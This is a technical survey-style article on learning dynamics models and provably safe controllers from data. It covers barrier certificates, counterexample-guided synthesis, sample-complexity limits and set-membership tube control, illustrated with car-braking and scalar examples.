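# Learning a Dynamics Model and a Safe Controller Together from Data and a Safety Specification

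## The problem of learning a model and a safe controller from data

Learning a safe controller from data is a problem shared by control engineering, machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. An engineer has recordings of a machine that no available equation describes well enough, and a safety condition that the machine must never violate. The engineer wants to use these to obtain a model that predicts the machine's behaviour and a controller that keeps the machine within the condition, with reason to believe that the controller will succeed. Classical methods for proving a controller safe start from an accurate mathematical model, but in practice the model is often missing, too simple, or too complicated to use. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, attribute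 the field's growth to this problem and estimate that there are a few hundred articles on proving properties of systems without an explicit model.

### The terms, with a car as the example

As an example, a car follows another on a motorway, and the car in front holds a steady speed. The *state* is the list of numbers that affect what happens next. Here these are the gap g between the cars, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second, which is positive while the gap shrinks. The *input* is what the controller can set, here the brake pedal position u, from 0 to 1. Time advances in steps, say of one second, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of states the car passes through.

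A *dynamics model* is a rule that gives the next state, or the set of possible next states, from the present state and the input. If pedal position u takes a(u) metres per second off the car's speed in each second, schoolbook mechanics gives

v⁺ = v − a(u) and g⁺ = g − v + a(u)/2,

where the plus sign marks the value one step later. The equations are certain but the function a(u) is not. It depends on the tyres, the load and the road, and the engineer has to learn it from recorded drives.

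A *controller* (a *policy*, in reinforcement learning) is a rule that chooses the input from what the sensors have observed. The car and its controller together form a *closed loop*. A *global safety specification* is a condition that the state of the closed loop must satisfy at all times, here that the gap never falls below 5 metres. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) use nearly the same condition, that an autonomous vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. They point out that such a condition is easy to write down even when nobody knows how to specify some of the vehicle's learned parts, such as an object recogniser.

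### The formal problem

Write x for the state and x⁺ = f(x, u) for the real system, where f is unknown. The engineer starts with:

- recorded triples (x, u, x⁺), each made up of a state, the input applied there and the state that followed;
- prior assumptions about f, for instance that it is linear, or that it cannot change faster than a known rate;
- a set of unsafe states.

The problem is to find a model, a controller π and a set of initial states such that no trajectory of the real closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), that starts in the initial set ever enters the unsafe set. The difficulty is that f is the real dynamics, not the fitted model.

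The prior assumptions are necessary because a finite set of recordings does not by itself limit what the system might do at a state nobody has visited. The models that agree with both the data and the assumptions form the *consistent set*. An empty set of initial states would solve the problem trivially, so a useful solution has a large set, and usually a controller that also performs a task. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes a broader problem in which the cost function, system model and constraints may all be unknown at first, whereas here the constraint is known from the start. Some versions of the problem have stricter requirements. For example, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, call a system safe only if it avoids the unsafe states under every possible sequence of outside inputs,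 such as changes of speed by the car in front.

### Why a good average fit is not enough

Fitting the model that best predicts the recordings and then designing a controller for it can produce an unsafe controller, even if the model's average error on the recordings is close to zero. Suppose the recordings come from ordinary trips on which nobody pressed the brake pedal beyond 0.3, and that the line a(u) = 6u fits them almost perfectly. The fitted model then predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² at full pedal. A car that closes at 12 m/s would need 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres to lose that speed, so a controller designed on this model can let the gap shrink to 17 metres before it brakes hard and still keep the required 5 metres. On a wet road, however, the tyres slide and full pedal gives only 4 m/s². The car now needs 18 metres and hits the one in front. No recording covered the state and input that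 the controller reached, and the late approach looked safe because of the braking that the model predicted there.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this *model exploitation*. The term became standard only after 2018, though control theorists described related problems in the 1990s. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) measures it by how far the reward a policy earns in reality falls short of the reward it earns in the model. The paper's bound on this shortfall depends on the worst mismatch between the model and reality in the region where the agent uses the model, and on how many steps ahead the agent plans, but not on the average mismatch over the training data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that the two steps have different objectives, because the fitting step minimises prediction error while the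 control step maximises reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, a learned model either ranks all policies in a sufficiently rich set exactly as the real system does or ranks some pair in the wrong order. The result excludes degenerate cases in which all policies score alike. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not avoid this problem.

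What does help is a short horizon. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, and let ε be the size of ranking mistake that the designer will tolerate. Then no mistake larger than ε can occur as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is 11 steps. The theorem is about rewards, and many of the inversions it guarantees may be too small to matter, so it does not rule out safe controllers. But even with a worst-case error of one per cent, the guarantee covers only about a dozen steps, while a global safety specification must hold indefinitely.

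### The inclusion argument

Suppose the model gives a set F(x, u) of possible next states instead of a single guess, and this set always contains the real next state f(x, u). If the real system and the model start in the same state, then by induction the real state is among those the model allows at every later step. Every real trajectory is therefore also a trajectory of the model, so a proof that no trajectory of the model enters the unsafe set covers the real system too, even if f is unknown.

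For the car, the engineer replaces the single number 6 with an interval, say 4 to 7 for braking at full pedal, and designs for the worst value in it. To guarantee safety, hard braking from a closing speed of 12 must now begin at 23 metres instead of 17. In general, a simple way to build F is to surround one prediction with a ball whose radius is a *model-error bound*, a number that the gap between prediction and truth is assumed or shown not to exceed.

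The same argument works for *reachable sets*, which hold every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, require the model's reachable set to contain the real system's at every time step. They add bounded uncertain terms to an ordinary model and look for the smallest uncertainty that still encloses every measured trajectory. On a test bench for car brakes, one such model covered all operating conditions and hardware variants, and recordings of inputs and outputs were enough to enclose the behaviour of a hydraulic unit whose internals were hidden. They also prove that containment still holds when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, which is how a controller is connected to the machine it steers.

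According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from a model to the system if and only if the model's sets always contain the system's behavior, but a finite number of measurements can check this only for the cases measured. Lützow and colleagues therefore offer a statistical guarantee rather than a certain one. The sets must also be small, because a model that allows every behavior contains every system but can't be used to prove safety.

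### Barrier certificates

A proof about the model must still cover infinitely many time steps, and computing reachable sets one after another never finishes. A *barrier certificate* reduces the task to a single step. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state, together with a level η, such that:

1. B is at most η on every initial state;
2. B is above η on every unsafe state;
3. B never passes from at most η to above η in one step, whichever of the allowed next states occurs.

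A trajectory that starts where B is at most η then stays where B is at most η, so it never reaches an unsafe state, where B is greater than η. These states form an *invariant set* because the closed loop never leaves the set once inside.

For the car with braking between 4 and 7, the function B = v²/8 − g works with η = −5, where v² is taken as zero when the gap is growing. The value −B is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on with the weakest brakes in the interval. Any gap under 5 metres puts B above −5, as the second condition requires. Full braking never raises B, so a controller can choose any input until one gentler than full braking could push B above −5, and must then brake fully.

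The safety condition alone would not have worked as a certificate, because a car 6 metres behind another and closing at 12 metres per second is safe now but cannot stay safe. *Formal Inductive Synthesis* (Seshia, 2016) gives a small arithmetical example of the same problem. Two whole numbers x and y start at 1, and each step replaces both by their sum. Assuming only that y is at least 1 now is not enough to prove that it always will be, because x might be −5. Adding the claim that x is also at least 1 makes the proof work. Much of the work in proving safety is finding such an extra claim.

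When the engineer has not yet chosen the controller, the third condition requires that a suitable input exist at each state, and the controller picks one. Samari and colleagues relax this version by letting B rise by up to c in each step, and they require B to be at least some higher level γ on the unsafe states. Safety then holds over a *horizon* of T steps if η + cT < γ. With η = 0, γ = 1 and c = 0.01, the guarantee covers up to 99 steps, while c = 0 makes it permanent. In continuous time there is no next step, so *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) instead requires B to be decreasing wherever it equals the level.

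Samari and colleagues warn that a failed search for B does not show whether the system is safe. *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate, since a function that is 0 on the reachable states and 1 everywhere else qualifies. But that function is usually impossible to compute, so in practice engineers search a restricted family of functions, such as polynomials of a fixed degree.

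### Induction, deduction and the counterexample-guided loop

This problem combines induction and deduction. Induction infers a general rule from particular examples, as when a learner fits a(u) to recorded drives. Deduction applies general rules to reach conclusions about particular cases, as when a solver shows that no state violates the third condition. A rule inferred by induction can be wrong about cases not in the examples, and deduction needs general rules to start from.

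In a *counterexample-guided loop*, a learner proposes a candidate that fits all the examples so far, and a checker searches for a case where the candidate fails. If the checker finds one, it adds the case to the examples and the learner tries again; if the checker proves that none exists, the loop ends. In Seshia's lecture, the task is to find a formula for the larger of two numbers x and y. The learner first proposes x, which fails when x = 0 and y = 1. It then proposes y, which fails when x = 1 and y = 0. Its third proposal, the constant 1, fits both examples but fails when both numbers are 0. The fourth, "if x ≤ y then y, else x", passes, so the learner needed only three examples to find a formula that works for infinitely many pairs.

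*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) develops a theory of such loops. The result of a loop must meet a formal specification exactly, whereas ordinary machine learning tolerates some misclassified cases. The designer also builds the source of examples as part of the method, instead of drawing them at random as is usual in machine learning. The loop is certain to end when there are finitely many candidates, but it may run forever when there are infinitely many, as there are in most families of controllers and certificates.

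In control, the learner proposes a certificate, a controller or both, and the checker searches for a state that violates one of the three conditions. The checker needs a model to compute next states, so a successful check shows only that the conditions hold for the model. Extending this result to the machine requires the inclusion argument or an alternative to it.

In *Sciduction*, Seshia (2012) described in general terms how a method's correctness depends on its assumptions. Sciduction, short for structure-constrained induction and deduction, combines a learner, a deductive engine that answers the learner's queries, and a *structure hypothesis*, which restricts the form of the solution. Seshia requires such a method to be conditionally sound, which means that its output must be correct if the structure hypothesis is valid. The hypothesis is valid if, whenever a solution exists, one of the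 assumed form also exists. Counterexample-guided loops, already used to write programs and simplify circuit models, are special cases of sciduction.

One of Seshia's examples is a controller for a three-gear automatic transmission. The safety condition required a speed between 0 and 60, and an efficiency of at least 0.5 whenever the speed was at least 5. The method assumed that the safe speeds for each gear change form a single interval with endpoints on a known grid. The learner found the endpoints by binary search, using a numerical simulator to label each trial speed safe or unsafe. The safe interval it found for changing from first to second gear was 13.29 to 26.70. The result is provably correct if the simulator is exact and each quantity only rises or only falls while the car stays in one gear. Otherwise, Seshia writes, someone must verify the controller separately. The method learned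 only the controller, because the equations of motion in each gear were already known.

When a system is unknown, its model must also be learned. Seshia and colleagues call this problem environment modelling and list it first among their five challenges for verified AI. Engineers who verify computer hardware can let the environment do anything within broad limits, while for a car in rush-hour traffic nobody can even list all the relevant variables, and a model broad enough to be safe produces so many false alarms that the verification is useless. Seshia and colleagues recommend learning the model from data, carrying the uncertainty in its parameters into the proof, and having the system monitor at run time the assumptions its safety depends on.

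### Three workflows

Researchers combine model fitting and controller design in three ways. The oldest, which Samari and colleagues call the indirect approach, is to fit a model first and then design a controller for it. This lets engineers use the full range of classical control methods, but the controller is only as good as the model, and the model's error is hard to bound for nonlinear systems.

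A *direct method* computes the controller or the certificate from the recordings without first fitting a single model. For example, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) builds a barrier function from sampled single steps of a system. Its guarantee still requires the system to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that next states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states and inputs that led to them. Researchers disagree about whether skipping the model is an advantage.

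In the third workflow, the engineer fits the model and designs the controller together. As with the wet road, which parts of the model have to be accurate depends on where the controller takes the system, and the engineer cannot know that before there is a controller. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, learn a model in which the input enters linearly, because this form makes the safety condition easy to enforce while the controller learns. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe Dyna-SAuR, a system that learns a model and, within it, a filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest acceptable ones. Dangerous actions include those that lead into regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. The filter is similar to a *shield*, a component that checks each proposed action at run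 time and replaces those it cannot show to be safe, but the filter is learned. The controller explores behind the filter, the new data improve the model, and the permitted region grows. Because Dyna-SAuR relies on sampled trajectories, it has no rigorous guarantee.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers back the resulting controllers with six kinds of evidence:

- Theorems about data establish what a finite set of recordings can settle, and under which assumptions.
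- Proofs over sets of models show that one controller is safe for every system the data and assumptions leave open.
- Solver checks search a whole region of states, or every run of a finite model, for a violation and either find one or prove there is none.
- Statistical bounds limit the probability of a violation, or of having drawn misleading data.
- Simulation experiments count how often a controller breaks the condition in a simulated system, during learning or after it.
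- Robot trials do the same on hardware, with real friction, delay and sensor noise, but over far fewer runs.

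## Theorems on what finite data can establish

Data alone cannot show that a controller π is safe in unrecorded situations. Let f be any system consistent with a finite data set, and suppose the closed loop passes through a state z where the data contain no example of the input π(z). Define a second system f′ that equals f everywhere except at (z, π(z)), where it jumps to an unsafe state. Both systems are consistent with the data, but the controller fails on f′, so no method that uses only the data can certify the controller. The only exception is a closed loop that exactly repeats recorded steps, and even then the engineer must assume that the system responds the same way each time to the same state and input.

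The samples cannot establish safety even if the system is required to be smooth, which rules out a seemingly unphysical jump at a single point. Let r be the distance from (z, π(z)) to the nearest recorded sample. Adding a smooth bump to f inside the ball of radius r around (z, π(z)) leaves every sample unchanged, and the bump can be high enough to push the next state into the unsafe set. For example, if the engineer has tested the car's brakes at every tenth of the pedal's travel, brakes that lose all their force between 0.94 and 0.96 of that travel are consistent with every test. A bump that moves the next state by h must have a slope of at least h/r somewhere, so an upper limit on the slope can exclude it.

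### Assumptions that close the gap

Samari and colleagues call the step from recorded to unrecorded behaviour a central challenge for direct methods. They sort the resulting guarantees into statistical ones, ones based on Lipschitz continuity and ones based on the system's structure. Leaving statistics aside, the main assumptions have these effects in the car example:

- A bound on how fast the dynamics change extends each sample to its neighbourhood. Suppose the deceleration can change by at most 10 m/s² over the pedal's full travel, and tests give 5.4 at u = 0.9 and 6.0 at u = 1. At u = 0.95 it must then lie between 5.5 and 5.9.
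- A noise bound lets a measurement exclude models. If a sensor can be wrong by any amount, no reading rules anything out. If its error is at most 0.2, a reading of 5.4 excludes every model that puts the true value outside 5.2 to 5.6.
- A known family of equations extends a few samples to the whole state space. If a(u) = θu, one exact measurement gives θ and therefore the deceleration at every pedal position. This was the assumption that failed on the wet road.
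- Known structure can give one-sided limits. If pressing harder never brakes less, then 1.8 m/s² measured at u = 0.3 is a lower limit for every harder press. This still holds on the wet road, but a car closing at 12 m/s must now allow 40 metres to lose that speed.

Using the bound on the rate of change requires no knowledge of the equations, but it requires a lot of data. To predict the next state to within ε when the Lipschitz constant is L, the engineer needs a sample within ε/L of every state and input. If each of the d variables ranges from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest difference in any variable, this takes about (L/(2ε))^d samples. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the car's three variables require 125,000 samples, and a robot with twelve variables requires over 10²⁰.

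The engineer must also know or estimate L. Strong and colleagues assume a known constant, which need not be the smallest possible, and consider this reasonable because many methods estimate it from data. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) computes the initial states from which a system can avoid the unsafe set over a given horizon, and it also allows L to be known in advance or estimated. But the steepest slope between recorded samples is only a lower limit on the true constant, and the bump is steep where there are no samples. A guarantee that uses an estimated L therefore needs a further assumption about the estimate.

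The same kind of bound can also show what a controller can certainly do. *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2019) assumes that the engineer knows every velocity the inputs can produce at one state. At another state this set of velocities may differ, but the distance between the two states limits how much. Any velocity in all the possible sets is certainly available there, and the engineer uses only such velocities to find states that the system can certainly reach.

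### Collecting the data safely

Gathering recordings is risky, because the machine may leave the safe region while the engineer is still learning how it behaves. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a mathematical problem. The unknown system is x⁺ = f(x), either a system without inputs or a closed loop under a fixed controller, and its state must stay in a safety region S. The engineer starts with an uncertainty set U₀ of maps that f might be. After k recorded trajectories, the consistent set U_k contains the maps in U₀ that reproduce all of them.

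A starting state is *T-step safe* if every map in U_k keeps it in S for T steps. The engineer may start the system only from such states. Each trajectory can remove maps from U_k, which can enlarge the set of T-step safe states but never shrink it. Learning succeeds when the remaining maps agree to a chosen accuracy on all the states that are safe under the real system.

In one of the paper's examples, the state has two variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3, and each step multiplies the state by an unknown 2×2 matrix. The engineer knows that the diagonal entries are between 1 and 2 and the off-diagonal entries are between 0 and 1. Initially, (1, 1) is the only starting state that is safe for one step under every such matrix. The real system takes it to (1, 2), so the first row of the matrix must be (1, 0) and the second row must sum to 2. Every remaining matrix also keeps (2,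 1) safe for one step, although some of the original matrices would have sent its first coordinate to 5. The system takes (2, 1) to (2, 3), which leaves only one possible matrix. If the engineer had to choose all the starting states in advance, only (1, 1) would be safe to use, and it would not be enough to identify the matrix.

For linear systems, how well we can solve the problem depends on the horizon. In the table, n is the number of state variables and S is a region with flat faces. Linear and semidefinite programs are optimisation problems that computers solve efficiently.

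| Horizon | Initial uncertainty set | Safe starting states | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | region with flat faces | exact, by linear programming | at most n, or a proof that safe learning is impossible |
| 2 steps | ellipsoid | exact, by semidefinite programming | n/2, rounded up, for almost every system |
| Unlimited | region with flat faces, containing only stable matrices | a subset, by semidefinite programming | one, for almost every system |

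After one step the state is Ax, which is linear in the unknown entries of A, so finding the worst case over all the matrices is a linear program. After two steps the state is A²x, which is quadratic in those entries. The S-lemma, a theorem about when one quadratic inequality implies another, still gives an exact answer. Ahmadi and colleagues expect no efficient exact method for three steps or more. Even when A is known, deciding whether a given starting state stays safe forever is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

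The unlimited case also requires more prior knowledge, because the engineer has to rule out instability before taking the first measurement. If S is bounded and the safe starting states are to fill a region rather than a line or a point, then provably no matrix in U₀ can have a mode that grows over time. The method assumes slightly more, that every matrix in U₀ is stable and so brings the state back towards zero by itself.

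Several results extend to bounded measurement noise and to nonlinear systems made up of a linear part and a remainder of bounded growth. Choosing inputs as well as starting states is harder, and the results for that case cover only one-step safety.

### Why "always" is harder than "for H steps"

For systems with random behaviour, a long horizon makes both learning and computation difficult. Suppose a controller causes a violation with probability p at each step. If p is one in a million, the controller has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but it is certain to fail eventually. Data can hardly distinguish it from a controller with p = 0, which never fails.

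The usual setting for such results is a *Markov decision process*, in which each state and action determine the probabilities of the next states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) adapts an earlier example to construct a process in which some policy stays safe forever with probability 1. For any δ above zero, there is a model whose transition probabilities are all within δ of the true ones, but whose best policies have probability 0 of staying safe forever in the real process.

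Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on infinite sequences of states, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, for any ε and δ the user chooses, its policy comes within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples it needs is bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such an algorithm exists for an LTL condition if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the condition holds. "Safe for 100 steps" meets this requirement, but "always safe" does not, because a violation can follow any safe beginning.

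The proof uses two processes that look alike until a rare event occurs. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In one process, the first action leads to a goal with probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. In the other process the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Until the agent has seen an exit from g, it can do no better than guess, and with N samples the chance of having seen one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. To succeed in both processes with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner therefore needs

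N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. The same argument applies to "never enter the trap" as to "eventually reach the goal". Yang and colleagues extend it to every other condition that no fixed number of steps can decide, by relabelling the states of a similar pair of processes. They also ran several published learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for reliable success rose steeply as p fell.

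The theorem applies to algorithms that must work in every Markov decision process, so it does not rule out proving permanent safety for a smaller class of systems.

### Ways around the result

Yang and colleagues list four ways to avoid this limit. The designer can specify a finite horizon, accept whatever accuracy the data allow, replace the condition with a less demanding one, or assume more about the environment. Designers who take the third approach often discount the future, so late violations count for little. A global safety specification does not allow this, because it treats a violation after ten years the same as one in the first second.

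The most common extra assumption is a lower limit p_min on every nonzero transition probability, which prevents a dangerous transition from being too rare to observe. The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead requires the *recurrence time*, the number of steps after which a run has, with high probability, entered a group of states that it will never leave and visited each of them twice. Given this number, the algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. An engineer who knows p_min can calculate an upper limit on the recurrence time, but it can be enormous. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of error, the limit is about 600 billion steps.

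The same obstacle arises when checking a finished controller. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to certify that a given policy will reach a target with probability 1. The certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount at every step until the policy reaches the target. The paper proves that, without further information, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to learn such a certificate, or even to check a proposed one. This is because the only step towards the target may be very rare, and until it occurs the system looks the same as one in which the target is unreachable.

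If p_min is known, one can learn a certificate by estimating a model and calculating the expected time to the target from each state. The bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of steps to the target. The check for whether the certificate carries over to the real system is also conservative. The certificate was valid in all seven test problems, but the check confirmed it in only four.

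*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that p_min is known. At each stage k, its algorithm guesses that p_min is 1/2^k and halves its permitted error and chance of failure. The guess eventually drops below the true value. Because the chances of failure have a finite sum, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards, with probability 1. However, that stage depends on unknown properties of the system, so an engineer cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it and cannot use the result to approve the controller produced at any given stage.

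These two 2026 papers share an author, Suguman Bansal, but differ on how restrictive the assumption is. Akshay and colleagues call a known p_min a mild restriction, while Palasamudram and colleagues write that such quantities are typically unknown. Both can be right, because the designer of a randomised communication protocol can read the probabilities off the design, but nobody can do that for road traffic.

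### How many samples a linear system needs

If a system is known to be linear, rare transitions are not a problem, because what the engineer learns in one part of the state space holds everywhere. Without noise, n independent samples determine a system with n state variables and no input. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Werner and Peherstorfer that a noise-free linear system can be stabilised with less data than it takes to identify it.

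Earlier studies found that, with noise, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of state variables if certain other properties of the system are held fixed. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that those properties can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. This happens in some systems with fewer inputs than state variables, where an input must act on some variables through others. Under added conditions that keep the system clearly controllable, the number of samples needed is at most exponential in the controllability index, which measures how indirectly the inputs act.

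Suppose ten variables form a chain. The input drives the first variable, each variable passes a tenth of its value to the next, and random disturbances of size about 1 hit only the last. An input of size 1 reaches the ninth variable as 10⁻⁸. To measure how the ninth variable affects the tenth, the engineer must average over about 10¹⁶ samples or use an input a hundred million times larger. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proves that learning some classes of systems, even ones that are far from uncontrollable, requires either exponentially many samples or exponentially large inputs.

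*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that can be easy to identify, because the noise disturbs every part of them, but that still take exponentially many samples to learn to stabilise. A model can therefore be accurate by ordinary standards and still not accurate enough to choose a stabilising controller. These results matter for safety because a linear closed loop with a growing mode eventually leaves any bounded region from almost every starting state. Stability alone does not guarantee safety, however, because a stable system can still leave the safe region before it settles.

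### Guaranteed Safe AI and open environments

The same question about assumptions arises in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes three components for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

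The main objection is that nobody can justify the necessary assumptions for an open environment. Engineers can measure a car's brakes on a test track and defend a limit on how quickly they change. Nobody can list the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic, a city or the internet, let alone state their limits. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

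The proposed guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which may represent uncertainty instead of making a single prediction. This answers the objection that the proposal promises certainty about the world, but someone must still argue that the model's range of possibilities includes what will actually happen. Assigning probabilities to the possible models does not remove this need, because no amount of data can raise a model's probability from zero.

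Seshia, who co-wrote the proposal, recommends monitoring the assumptions at run time. This helps only if a safe response is still available when the monitor detects a problem. On the wet road, a car closing at 12 m/s must start braking at 23 metres, so a monitor that detects the loss of grip at 17 metres detects it too late.

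## Proofs that hold for every model the data allow

*Set-membership* methods apply the inclusion argument to the consistent set by looking for one controller that is safe for every model in the set. These methods are easiest to understand for a system with one state variable and one unknown number.

### A worked example

Let the system be x⁺ = ax + u + w, where the engineer does not know a. The input u has magnitude at most 0.5, the noise w has magnitude at most 0.1, and safety means x stays between −1 and 1.

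In the first recording, x = 0.5, u = 0 and x⁺ = 0.65. This gives 0.65 = 0.5a + w, so a = (0.65 − w)/0.5. Since w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the consistent set is the interval of a from 1.1 to 1.5.

The engineer now wants the largest r for which some controller keeps x between −r and r, whatever the value of a in the interval. The hardest case is x = r with a = 1.5 and the noise pushing outwards. Even with full input towards zero, the next state is 1.5r − 0.5 + 0.1, which is at most r only if r ≤ 0.8. The controller u = −0.625x achieves this limit. It turns the system into x⁺ = (a − 0.625)x + w, so with a = 1.5 and the worst noise, x = 0.8 moves to 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.8. From x = 0.9, no controller is certain to succeed, because the same a and worst noise move the state to 0.95 and then to 1.025 despite full input.

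In the second recording, x = 1, u = −0.5 and x⁺ = 0.75, which gives 0.75 = a − 0.5 + w. So a = 1.25 − w, which lies between 1.15 and 1.35. This interval is inside the first one, so it is the new consistent set. The controller u = −0.5x gives x⁺ = (a − 0.5)x + w, where a − 0.5 is at most 0.85. From anywhere in the safe range, the next state is at most 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95 in size, so the controller is safe on the whole range.

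The engineer took a risk to get the second recording, because x = 1 was outside the certified interval and the next state could have been 1.1. Starting from 0.8 with full input would have been safe. If the next state had then been 0.5, the engineer would have learned that a is between 1.125 and 1.375. That would also have been enough, because any upper limit on a up to 1.4 certifies the whole range.

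Suppose the noise can in fact reach 0.2. The first recording then allows any a from 0.9 to 1.7 and the second any a from 1.05 to 1.45, so the consistent set is [1.05, 1.45]. Under u = −0.5x, the state can go from 1 to 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15, so the certificate no longer holds. With the worst noise, a state that starts at zero can leave the safe range in six steps. The correct interval comes from 1.45r − 0.5 + 0.2 ≤ r, which gives r ≤ 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67. This interval also requires a stronger controller, u = −0.75x.

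This error cannot be detected from the recordings, because they are consistent with a noise bound of 0.2, 0.1 or even 0.02. A bound that is too small can be detected only when no value of a fits all the recordings, which here happens for bounds below about 0.017.

### From unknown numbers to unknown functions

The example relied on knowing that the system is linear. Sadraddini and Belta (2018), in *Formal Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Identification and Control Synthesis*, assume only a limit on how fast the dynamics change. For any two transitions of the system, one from (x₁, u₁) to x₁⁺ and one from (x₂, u₂) to x₂⁺, they require

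‖x₂⁺ − x₁⁺‖ ≤ κ₀ + κₓ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + κᵤ‖u₂ − u₁‖.

The engineer has to supply the three *continuity constants*. κₓ and κᵤ limit the effect of a change in the state and in the input, respectively. κ₀ limits how far apart two outcomes can be when the state and input are the same, so it is zero for a system without randomness.

Each recording then confines the next state at any new point (x, u) to a ball around the recorded next state. The ball's radius is the right-hand side of the inequality, with the distances measured from the new point to the recorded one. The next state must lie in all of these balls, and their intersection is the tightest set-valued model. It contains the real system, and any smaller model would leave out behaviour that the assumptions permit. The earlier estimate of the car's deceleration at u = 0.95, from tests at 0.9 and 1, was a one-dimensional case of this.

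This model has one ball per recording, which makes it too complicated for designing a controller. Sadraddini and Belta replace it with a *piecewise affine* model. Flat cuts divide the state space into regions, and in each region the next state is a linear function of the state and input, plus a constant, plus an unknown disturbance from a box. They compute this model in two stages:

1. **Fitting.** A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, chooses the cuts and the linear functions together. It minimises the largest error on any recording. The whole-number variables record on which side of each cut a sample lies.
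2. **Widening.** For each region and each coordinate, another program of this kind finds the point where the tightest model strays farthest from the fitted one. That distance becomes half the width of the box.

After the second stage, the piecewise affine model contains the tightest model and therefore the real system. It covers all behaviour the continuity constants allow, including at states with no recordings, unlike the reachset-conformant models of Lützow and colleagues, whose guarantee covers only the measured trajectories. A poor fit therefore makes the boxes larger, but the model still contains the real system. The method produces a valid model even from a single recording, though Sadraddini and Belta call such a model virtually useless for control.

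### Control inside a tube

When the model includes disturbances, the engineer cannot plan an exact trajectory. In *tube control*, the engineer plans a nominal trajectory as if there were no disturbance, and a feedback rule keeps the real state within a fixed set around it. This set, moved along the nominal trajectory, forms the tube.

In the scalar example with a between 1.15 and 1.35, let the nominal system be z⁺ = 1.25z + v, where v is the planned input. The real input is u = v − 1.25e, where e = x − z is the deviation from the plan. Subtracting the two equations gives

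e⁺ = (a − 1.25)e + (a − 1.25)z + w.

If the deviation is at most 0.2 and the plan stays within ±0.8, the next deviation is at most 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.2. The real state therefore never leaves the tube and stays between −1 and 1. The plan may use only four fifths of the safe range, to leave room for a deviation of 0.2, and only half of the input, because correcting that deviation can take an input of 0.25.

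Sadraddini and Belta use tubes for specifications in *signal temporal logic*, a language for conditions on numerical signals over time. Each formula gives a trajectory a score. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the score is zero or more, and the score is its margin. The condition "x is at least 0.2" has the score x − 0.2. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "always" takes the lowest over all later times. A formula may combine a part that must hold within a fixed time with a part that must always hold. The nominal plan ends in a loop that repeats forever, so it covers unlimited time.

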